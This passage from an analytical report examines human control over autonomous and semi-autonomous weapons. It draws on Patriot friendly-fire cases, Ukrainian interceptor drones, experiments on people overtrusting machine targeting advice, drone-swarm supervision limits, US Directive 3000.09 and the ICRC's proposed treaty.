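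A correction at any of these points might have saved White. A launch button would have given the operator one more chance to refuse, but an operator who had not examined the track would probably have pressed it.

The study's other evidence concerns attacks in which people made every decision. About half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties. CNA also reports that drone strikes in Afghanistan had a rate of civilian casualty incidents ten times that of strikes by crewed aircraft, even though drones had good cameras and precise weapons. It attributes the difference to a complicated command structure and poor information sharing, and limits the finding to that period and those conditions.

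From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan tried to reduce how many judgments soldiers had to make under pressure. They placed snipers in advance so that units would less often need artillery or bombs, and they used surveillance to learn what normal activity looked like. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent increase in casualties among international forces. Several changes happened together, so their separate effects cannot be determined from the figures, but the results support the idea that good preparation can protect civilians without exposing soldiers to more danger.

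These cases, like the Kabul strike, show that human control of firing does not always prevent mistakes, but a person can still reduce the harm. In one of CNA's examples, from Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a convoy for hours and reported it as a threat. The crew did not pass on analysts' warnings that the convoy included children. Helicopters attacked, and the pilots then saw people in bright clothing running from the vehicles, realised that they might be women, and stopped. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties, but continuing it could have caused more. The Tornado would also probably have survived if its attackers had waited.

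Early control can prevent a bad attack, and if it fails, late control can limit the attack. A defence against rocket-propelled grenades leaves no time for late control, so its safety depends on its design and on where and when the crew uses it. Patriot crews often have time for late control as well.

### Interceptor drones in Ukraine

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers against Ukrainian cities. The older propeller-driven version flies at about 180 kilometres per hour, so if radar detects one 25 kilometres away, the defenders have more than eight minutes to respond. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, newer jet-powered versions reach 500 to 600 kilometres per hour. At those speeds, the defenders have about two and a half to three minutes.

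Soldiers who shoot at the drones from close by have much less time. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that the faster drones can cut a mobile fire group's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Tripling the drones' speed would only cut a minute to 20 seconds, so the worst cases must also have another cause, such as later detection.

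Ukraine increasingly uses small interceptor drones that ram a Shahed or explode beside it. They are much cheaper than air defence missiles. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council reported that the country had made 100,000 in a year and that more than 60% of missions succeeded. According to a count cited by UNN, interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026. These figures include manually flown interceptors, so they do not measure the benefit of autonomy.

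One of the most automated interceptor drones comes from the Ukrainian company MaXon and costs about $3,500. DroneXL (2026) describes two steps for the operator. The first is to launch the interceptor, which flies to a set height and waits. The second is to select a Shahed on a screen of radar tracks and press "Start". Ukraine's Ministry of Defence does not name the company in *Next-generation interceptors*, but reports that the drone then flies to the target, recognises it and attacks without further help. The ministry says the system automates 95% of the interception and has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region.

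The 95% figure is a poor measure of who is in control, because the remaining 5% includes the choice of target. DroneXL (2026) reports that the system cannot launch on its own and takes over only after an operator authorises the attack. It is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon, although officials say it attacks autonomously.

The LITAVR, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, seems to keep a person involved for longer than MaXon's system does. 24 Kanal reports that it can fly the whole interception on its own, while the operator launches it and confirms the strike. MaXon's operator chooses a radar track, much as the Patriot crews did in 2003. If the LITAVR's operator confirms the strike after seeing the target through the drone's camera, that is a better check against attacking a friendly aircraft, but it requires a working video link near the end of the flight.

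Faster targets leave less time for the late check. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*, the LITAVR has a top speed of 350 kilometres per hour. If it chases an older Shahed from behind, it closes the last kilometre in about 21 seconds. A jet-powered drone flying at 550 kilometres per hour is too fast to chase, so the LITAVR has to approach it head-on, closing the last kilometre in 4 seconds. An operator could still select the drone on radar minutes earlier. Faster Shaheds therefore strengthen the case for automating the final approach more than the case for automating the choice of target.

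Most of the labour saving also comes from automating the flight. At 350 kilometres per hour, an interceptor takes nearly seven minutes to fly the LITAVR's stated range of 40 kilometres, so one pilot could fly at most about eight such missions an hour. If the flight were automated, an operator who needs 10 seconds to select each target could assign interceptors to 360 targets an hour. Automating target selection as well would help only if an attack were so large, or the operator so distracted, that the operator could not select targets fast enough.

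MaXon also wants one operator to run several launch sites from tens or hundreds of kilometres away, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit*. This would protect the operator but not the people who load the interceptors. Shooting down Shaheds mainly benefits civilians in the cities they attack, which is a strong reason to build interceptors but is not force protection.

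Ukrainian officials have wanted to go further for some time. In January 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, expected autonomous, AI-guided interceptors to be defending the country within months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine to close its skies with AI air defense system* (2026). By June, the MaXon system partly met that description, since it guided itself after a person had chosen the target.

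Fedorov is now developing another interceptor with Pavlo Yelizarov and a team of soldiers and engineers. He said in October that it had shot down two jet-powered Geran-5 drones on their way to Kyiv. InternetUA's *Fedorov on a new Ukrainian interceptor that shot down two jet-powered "Geran-5s"* (2026) reports that the developers want a later version to find and intercept Russian drones without an operator. That version would be an autonomous weapon, but the two interceptions predate it and are not evidence of how well it would choose targets.

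Ukraine is a comparatively safe place to try interceptors that choose their own targets because civil airliners have not flown there since the 2022 invasion. But Ukraine's own aircraft and long-range drones still use the same airspace. The interceptors would need reliable information about where those aircraft and drones were, which the Patriot crews lacked in 2003.

### From missiles to people and vehicles

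Two conditions favour automatic defence against missiles. The machine can usually distinguish a missile from everything else by its speed and course, and the defenders may die if they wait for a person to decide whether to fire. Either condition can hold without the other.

Automatic defences are easier to justify when targets are easy to identify and there is little time to decide. Both reasons are much weaker for an attack on people or vehicles among civilians. A fighter without a uniform may look and move like anyone else, and the same model of truck can carry shells or vegetables. Whether someone is a lawful target may depend on what they are doing or whether they are trying to surrender. CNA notes that a weapon good at identifying aircraft and missiles could not be expected to perform well against people unless it had been designed for that. A commander can also often wait before attacking.

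Even in the air, the first condition can fail. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Humans made that decision, but an automatic system would also have to distinguish an airliner from an attacker.

Another advantage for defenders is that they often know the area they are protecting. They can close airspace, mark safe routes and learn what normally passes through. Kallenborn argues that this control may make autonomous weapons more useful to defenders than to attackers. But a gun called "defensive" because of what it shoots at can also protect an invading army, so the label is no reason to think that the war is just.

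The best reply is that some attacks are as bounded as missile defence. Kallenborn cites weapons that hunt enemy radars, whose transmissions are far more distinctive than a truck's appearance. CNA adds that civilians are rare underwater, and that tanks and combat aircraft are easier to distinguish than individual fighters. It recommends using autonomous weapons in such settings first, then judging from that experience whether they suit harder ones.

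Offensive uses of autonomy are not all equally dangerous, and the argument that a person cannot approve an attack in time has to be made separately for each weapon. A radar may switch off before a person can approve an attack on it, which favours a weapon that can attack immediately. But the radar's signal does not show whether the radar is in an empty desert or beside a hospital, so someone has to know the area before launch. Radio barely works underwater, so there may be no practical way for a person to approve an attack by a weapon hunting submarines. If the commander can keep friendly submarines out of the area, autonomy there has much the same justification as it does in a warship's automatic defences.

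## Experiments on approving a machine's targets and supervising many drones

When there is time, an army can require a person to confirm every target that software proposes. This gives the person formal control, but it gives them effective control only if they would notice and refuse a wrong proposal. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving people bad advice.

The person can err through automation bias, which probably contributed to the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003, or through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that the cruiser's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

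### A simulated drone strike with random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to decide at 12 stops on a simulated drone flight whether to fire a missile. At each stop, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for either enemy fighters or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

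After the participant answered, a robot agreed or disagreed. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it could not process the images at all. It disagreed with half of the answers, regardless of whether they were right.

| | Experiment 1: university students | Experiment 2: American adults online |
|---|---|---|
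| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The reversal rates cover every disagreement, including those in which changing the first answer corrected a mistake. People were less likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. If the students were right about as often in these rounds as in the others, they gave up slightly more than half of their correct answers when the robot contradicted them.

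In the rounds where the robot disagreed, a student who ignored it would have stayed at about 72% accuracy, and one who always obeyed it would have fallen to about 28%. The students' actual accuracy in those rounds was 53.8%, a drop of about 18 percentage points. Because the robot disagreed only half the time, their accuracy over the whole task fell by about 9 points.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid had the same effect on students whether it was in the room or projected onto a screen. In the online experiment, participants still changed 65.1% of the answers disputed by a version that gave its verdicts in a text box. Participants switched from "enemy" to "civilian" more readily than the reverse, so wrong advice to hold fire swayed them more than wrong advice to kill.

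The percentages do not apply to trained crews, and Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to imitate military targeting. Their participants could not look for the symbol again, ask a colleague, or learn from experience how often the robot was wrong, all of which a drone crew can often do.

The effect of uncertainty probably does transfer to weapon crews. Students who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who did not. A crew with a blurred image and no second source is also uncertain and unable to check, much like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

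### Military cadets and the general public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task that people could check for themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds, and some of the features were partly or completely hidden. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answers.

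People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a machine, though the differences are modest.

Switching was sometimes right, since much of the advice was correct. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

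In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

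The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told that it was still in testing. The matched public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. An army would want anyone who approves targets to rely more on a well-tested adviser, and military training may help to teach this. But the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of person who goes to West Point.

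Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, about the same as the public's 45.1%. This is doubtful evidence of the widespread algorithm aversion that Kahn and colleagues infer, because the count seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The study counts 516 rounds for the cadets, very close to the 524 easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9).

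The cadets took a survey of about 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit. They were not spending hours approving real attacks, and the experiment could not test whether they would spot something the software had missed. Long shifts may matter a lot. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested how well people detected undersea threats and found that automatic cues did not improve detection when people were alert. With the cues, detection stayed steady as people tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

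People seem warier of a machine's moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military dilemmas, reports that participants often doubted whether a robot understood right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. People may not notice or admit their own deference, so these accounts are weaker evidence than a count of how often people changed their answers. This wariness may offer little protection, because targeting software usually presents its output as a fact about an image, such as "vehicle", rather than as a moral recommendation.

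### Expertise, and deciding before seeing the advice

The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

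Experience therefore helped, but the most expert group still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. These readers could examine the images themselves, so being able to check does not guarantee that people will keep checking. A targeting program that is usually right could lead a crew to stop checking in the same way. However, the experiment made errors unusually common, and radiologists in practice would have other information about a patient.

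One possible remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment that recorded participants' answers before and after AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by only 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students. At the overall rates, feedback improves average accuracy if it is right more than about a quarter of the time. But average accuracy is a poor standard for attacks, because missing an enemy truck and destroying a civilian one are not equally bad.

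The much smaller loss suggests that answering before seeing the advice helps, but the two medical experiments used different tasks and people, so something else may explain the difference. The drone-strike experiments are also a reason for caution, because participants there answered before the robot gave its opinion, and most of them still changed their answers when it disagreed. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so we cannot tell whether participants would otherwise have changed their answers even more often.

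Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. Answering before seeing the advice probably works best when the person can then go back to the evidence and find out why the software's answer differs. A drone crew would need good video and enough time to watch it again, which an operator responsible for many drones may not have.

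### How many drones one person can control

Supporters of autonomy often promise to save personnel by having one person control many drones. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can run effectively the fan-out. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* applies the standard formula to drones:

*drones per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

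Neglect time is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on the drone to restore its performance. Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

Suppose a drone can go 90 seconds without attention. If each drone needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, the operator can deal with three others before the first needs help again, and so can run four in all. If each needs 10 seconds, the operator can run ten.

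| Neglect time | Attention per drone | Drones per operator | Most decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 | 120 |
| 90 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 | 360 |
| 270 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 | 120 |

The last column assumes that the operator makes one decision each time they attend to a drone. The gain from the first row to the second comes entirely from the operator spending 20 seconds less on each drone, as the drones are no better at working alone.

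The formula gives ten drones whether the operator had used those 20 seconds to steer or to judge the target. If the operator had used them to steer, software can take over the steering and leave 10 seconds for judging the target, as before. If the operator had used all 30 seconds to judge the target, supervising the extra drones cuts the time for each judgement by two-thirds.

Better automatic flying can also lengthen the neglect time, as in the last row. The operator then runs ten drones and keeps the full 30 seconds for each, but still makes at most 120 decisions an hour. The additional drones can search a larger area, but they cannot attack more targets per hour unless the operator decides faster or one decision covers several targets.

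Faster decisions can increase mistakes more than they increase attacks. In an invented example, 5% of the targets the software proposes are wrong, and an operator catches 80% of these errors with 30 seconds per target but only 30% with 10 seconds. At 120 decisions an hour, the operator approves about one wrong target. At 360 an hour, the operator approves 12 or 13, more than ten times as many wrong targets for three times as many decisions. The loss of accuracy could be much smaller for easy targets, and ten seconds may be plenty for a Shahed on a radar screen. More time doesn't guarantee a correct decision either, since analysts watched the car in Kabul for eight hours and still misidentified it.

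Tests have found that the formula also tends to give too high a number. It assumes that drones need attention one after another, but a group often reaches its targets all at once. If ten drones arrive together and each needs 10 seconds, the last waits 90 seconds, and a truck at 60 km/h travels 1.5 kilometres in that time. If the operator also needs 5 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, the limit falls from ten drones to seven. The real limit depends partly on how long operators think they can leave a drone alone, which may differ from how long they actually can.

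### One person and more than 100 robots

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* also reverses the calculation, using the number of robots a person can run to find how much attention each requires. For one person to run 100 robots with a neglect time of 90 seconds, each robot could take only 0.9 seconds of attention. Nobody could judge 100 separate targets at that rate, so a person can command 100 robots only by giving orders to groups.

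DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested whether one person could supervise a swarm of robots in its OFFSET programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied the workload of swarm commanders during field exercises at US Army urban training sites (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023). According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commander chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, instead of driving individual vehicles, and could make small adjustments while the robots carried it out.

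Commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore physiological sensors. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying the estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions.

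This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a very large group, but not that the same person could approve attacks well. A few minutes of overload may do little harm while robots search a building, because they can carry on with the play. If several requests to fire arrive during those minutes, the person is likely to approve them without much thought or leave them waiting.

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one control station in 2015. It also cites a 2007 study that predicted a limit of five vehicles even with perfect autonomy, and says that 100 is possible today. Software has overcome the predicted limit for flight and coordination, but it has not comparably shortened the time a person needs to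 work out who is in a truck.

### Swarmer's groups in Ukraine

RUSI thinks that most of today's "swarms" are one operator with many machines, and that Ukraine has not used true swarms, which react to events together, on any meaningful scale. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer can in principle manage up to 690 drones. Swarmer had tested it successfully with up to 25 and was preparing a test with 100, but a typical combat group had only three: one reconnaissance drone and two bombers that could each carry up to 25 small bombs.

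The crew had an operator, a planner and a navigator, one person for each of the three drones. Three ordinary two-person crews would have had six people, so the software may have halved the number, though that is a smaller saving than the word "swarm" suggests.

The operator set the area where the drones would look for Russian positions, then ordered strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and could call off the mission. The software coordinated the bombers by working out when each should act, but the operator kept the firing decision, so this is a semi-autonomous weapon. How much thought the operator gives each target depends on how they use the system. With up to 50 bombs in the air, a single order could cover one trench the operator has studied or several positions the operator has barely looked at.

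### American trials in 2026

On January 8, 2026, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida launched four FPV drones at a row of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three to their targets, which exploded at almost the same time. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), a defence official said that a single operator had commanded three types of armed drone. The official did not say whether AI was involved. The trial demonstrated coordinated strikes but did not test target selection, since there was nothing the drones could have attacked by mistake.

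Five days later the Pentagon opened a $100 million competition for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into tasks for a mixed fleet. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan says that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. The results should eventually indicate how much work the software saves, but Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that they were still not public in November.

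OpenAI is working with two of the competing companies. Two people told Bloomberg that its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not control weapons or have authority over targets (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). This division is technically possible because software can turn "search the north side of the wood" into ten flight paths without deciding whom to attack. If the order is "destroy the vehicles in the wood", some other software or a person must decide what counts as one of those vehicles.

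DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) describes plans for a June event in Swarm Forge, a second and more ambitious Pentagon project. The event would involve swarms of at least four drones, automatic target recognition, and "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions that include finding and attacking targets. The Pentagon wanted "minimal operator intervention" but also "meaningful human command". A semi-autonomous swarm, in which a person chose each target and did little else, could meet both demands. On a looser reading, so could an autonomous swarm, in which a person chose an area and the drones attacked whatever they recognised there. The wording therefore leaves open the most important question, which is whether a person must choose each target.

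*AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) reports that in a June test in England, American, British and Australian soldiers programmed drone swarms that picked out targets in woodland by themselves. A swarm that only reports the targets it finds leaves the firing decision to a person.

### How many people a swarm saves

RUSI points out that drivers, engineers and other specialists support each operator, and a swarm still needs them. Suppose ten FPV drones need ten pilots and ten engineers to arm and launch them. If one operator can control all ten drones, the number of pilots falls by 90%, but the total number of people falls by only 45%, from 20 to 11. The unit may need fewer engineers if they can prepare the drones in advance, but this would be equally true if each drone had its own pilot.

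This improves force protection only if the nine pilots would otherwise have worked near the front. The engineers stay in danger either way.

A US Army test at Grafenwoehr, Germany, on November 12, 2026 addressed that remaining danger. Drones took off from an uncrewed ground vehicle and struck a target autonomously, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026). One of the Army's aims is to reduce soldiers' exposure, and the ground vehicle can do this by carrying the drones forward so that a launch crew doesn't have to. It would protect that crew just as well if a person in the rear approved every target.

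## What the rules require of the person who fires

American policy, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires human judgment but does not require a person to approve every target. Commanders can exercise much of that judgment before they launch a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest.

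### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is mainly a design rule, and the Department of Defense lists what a weapon's makers and testers must establish. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get the operator's input before continuing. Faults must also be unlikely to make it attack the wrong target or let an outsider take control.

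Suppose a commander sends drones to hunt tanks in a wood for 20 minutes. A drone that has found nothing by then must stop searching unless an operator tells it to continue. If the commander meant the hunt to cover only the wood, a drone may not follow a tank into the next village.

The directive also requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and to follow the laws of war, the weapon's safety rules and their orders on when to use force. A commander who sent an approved weapon into an area without finding out who was there could still break these rules.

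The directive never defines an "appropriate" level of judgment. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes it as a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the kind of fighting and the machine's function. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive also does not establish who decides what is appropriate. The group noticed that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which signals a legal duty, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change only followed the department's style guide.

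The standard needs some flexibility because it has to cover both a Reaper crew that watches a car for eight hours and a ship's gun with two seconds to fire. But a standard this loose makes it hard to show that any particular weapon violates it.

Officials and analysts disagree about whether the directive requires a "human in the loop". A defence official said in June 2026 that it does, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase had never appeared in the policy. The revision did not add the requirement, and a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new text did not prohibit any particular weapon.

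CSIS has the better reading of the directive. The directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that can attack without further human intervention, then sets out how to get them approved. It could not do that if it required a person to intervene in every attack. The official may have been describing current American practice, which can be stricter than the policy.

### Senior review and the exemptions

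Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Before development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American military officer. Before troops receive it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check the plans for testing, training and legal review, and check whether the design allows for human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

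Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, vehicle or ship against sudden or very large attacks, as long as they target objects, not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against objects.

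The second exemption is closely tied to force protection because it covers weapons that defend places with soldiers in them when there may be no time to ask anyone for approval. The third, which the Pentagon added in 2023, is harder to justify as force protection. An uncrewed boat that fires automatically to save itself is protecting equipment, although soldiers elsewhere may depend on that equipment.

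If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link, as can happen under jamming, it must not choose a target that an operator had not already selected. A drone that has locked on to a truck may therefore finish its attack, but it must not look for another truck if the first one escapes.

Outsiders can rarely check how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has revealed little about which weapons have gone through review. A long review could mean careful scrutiny, but it could also lead developers to avoid review by designing weapons that qualify for an exemption.

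### Changes in 2026

The White House ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revision. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. Under the same order, commanders must remain responsible and accountable for their use of AI. According to CSIS, the order also put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

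On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require human judgment and make people ultimately responsible for autonomous weapons. If Congress enacted such rules, a defence secretary could no longer remove them by rewriting a directive. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee also largely endorsed these weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

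The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Under the memo, officials are to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, but the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The deadlines Vincent lists concern the command's staff, powers and leadership, not who must approve an attack.

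### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC proposed a two-tier approach in 2021, and many states now support some version of it. In August 2026 the ICRC published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026).

The first tier is a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that people design or use to attack human beings. The ICRC considers it ethically unacceptable to leave a killing to a sensor and a general description of a target. It also doubts that a machine can recognise when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

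The second tier would limit all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles. Their use would be limited in duration, area and scale, and allowed only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A person would have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off in time.

The limit on where these weapons may be used would prevent many mistakes, because the same software is far more likely to attack the wrong vehicle on a civilian road than on an empty battlefield. The ban on attacking people would hinder armies more, because it would rule out an automatic gun guarding a trench where signals are jammed, even if no civilian lived within 20 kilometres. This is one of the few cases in which autonomous fire might save soldiers when remote control could not.

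### "Meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It usually means that someone understands the weapon, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and can limit or stop the attack. The strictest versions would require a person to approve each target. Looser versions would let a commander exercise control in advance by choosing a small area, a short period and a narrow class of targets.

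The United States prefers "judgment" because it thinks "control" suggests that someone must operate the weapon by hand. In practice, the two terms can differ little. The Cove reports that one British document requires "appropriate human oversight", while another describes Britain's approach as meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. A weapon could satisfy all three wordings or none, depending on what officials consider appropriate.

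Approving each target does not guarantee meaningful control either. A standard that counted only button presses would have approved the Kabul strike.

### Ukraine's reported bar

According to reports on the quadcopter test near Bakhmut, Ukraine forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. This probably means that software may not make the final decision to attack. A literal reading would ban terminal guidance, in which software flies the final stage, but Ukraine's defence ministry tests drones that use it, buys them in large numbers and publicises their successes.

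Even this narrower rule is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's tests in Crimea, and it may not apply to interceptors that hit other drones. No text of the rule has been published, so it is better evidence of official caution than of what every unit does.

### Four weapons under four standards

The table shows what each standard would permit if it applied to whoever uses the weapon. But the directive binds only American forces, the ICRC's proposal is not law, and Ukraine's bar does not bind Russia.

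| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal | Meaningful human control | Ukraine's reported bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Allowed, no senior review | Allowed, not an autonomous weapon | Allowed, if the crew knows enough about the target | Allowed |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Allowed, no senior review if it attacks only the selected target | Allowed, if a person selected the specific target | Allowed, if the pilot had a clear look | Allowed in practice |
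| Molniya without an antenna, choosing what to hit | Limited, needs senior review | Barred in a city | Barred under most versions | Barred |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Limited to supervised defence, usually with no senior review | Limited to military objects, with supervision | Limited, under looser versions | Unclear |

All four standards would allow a Reaper, but the ordinary laws of war still require its commander to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions in each attack.

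An FPV drone with terminal guidance complies with the directive because a person chooses its target. The hardest case is a drone that locks on to an armoured vehicle, loses it and hits something else, as a Russian Lancet did in 2024. Under the directive, that would be an unintended attack, which testing should make unlikely. The drone would still not count as an autonomous weapon, although the pilot would have no more control over what it hit than if the drone had picked the target itself.

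For the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia, the table assumes that the target was the propane tank, not the petrol station that a person had reportedly chosen. The directive's answer depends on that assumption, but the ICRC's does not, because a city petrol station is not military by nature and there were civilians all around it. Even without a new treaty, it would be illegal for Russia to attack a petrol station that only civilians used, whatever the weapon.

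A Patriot guarding a base fits the exemption for defending crewed installations. The exemption's reach is less clear when the battery protects a moving army or a large area of airspace. Restricting targets to objects does not remove the danger to friendly pilots either, because an aircraft is an object with people inside. After the deaths in 2003, American commanders barred the automatic modes, which was more than any of these standards would necessarily have required.

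The directive and the ICRC conflict most clearly over the quadcopters near Bakhmut, which are not in the table and reportedly searched for soldiers as well as vehicles. Under the directive, American officials could approve such drones after a senior review. The ICRC would ban them even on a battlefield where every person was an enemy soldier.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and campaigners hope to repeat that success. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

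UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On November 18, the ICRC urged governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

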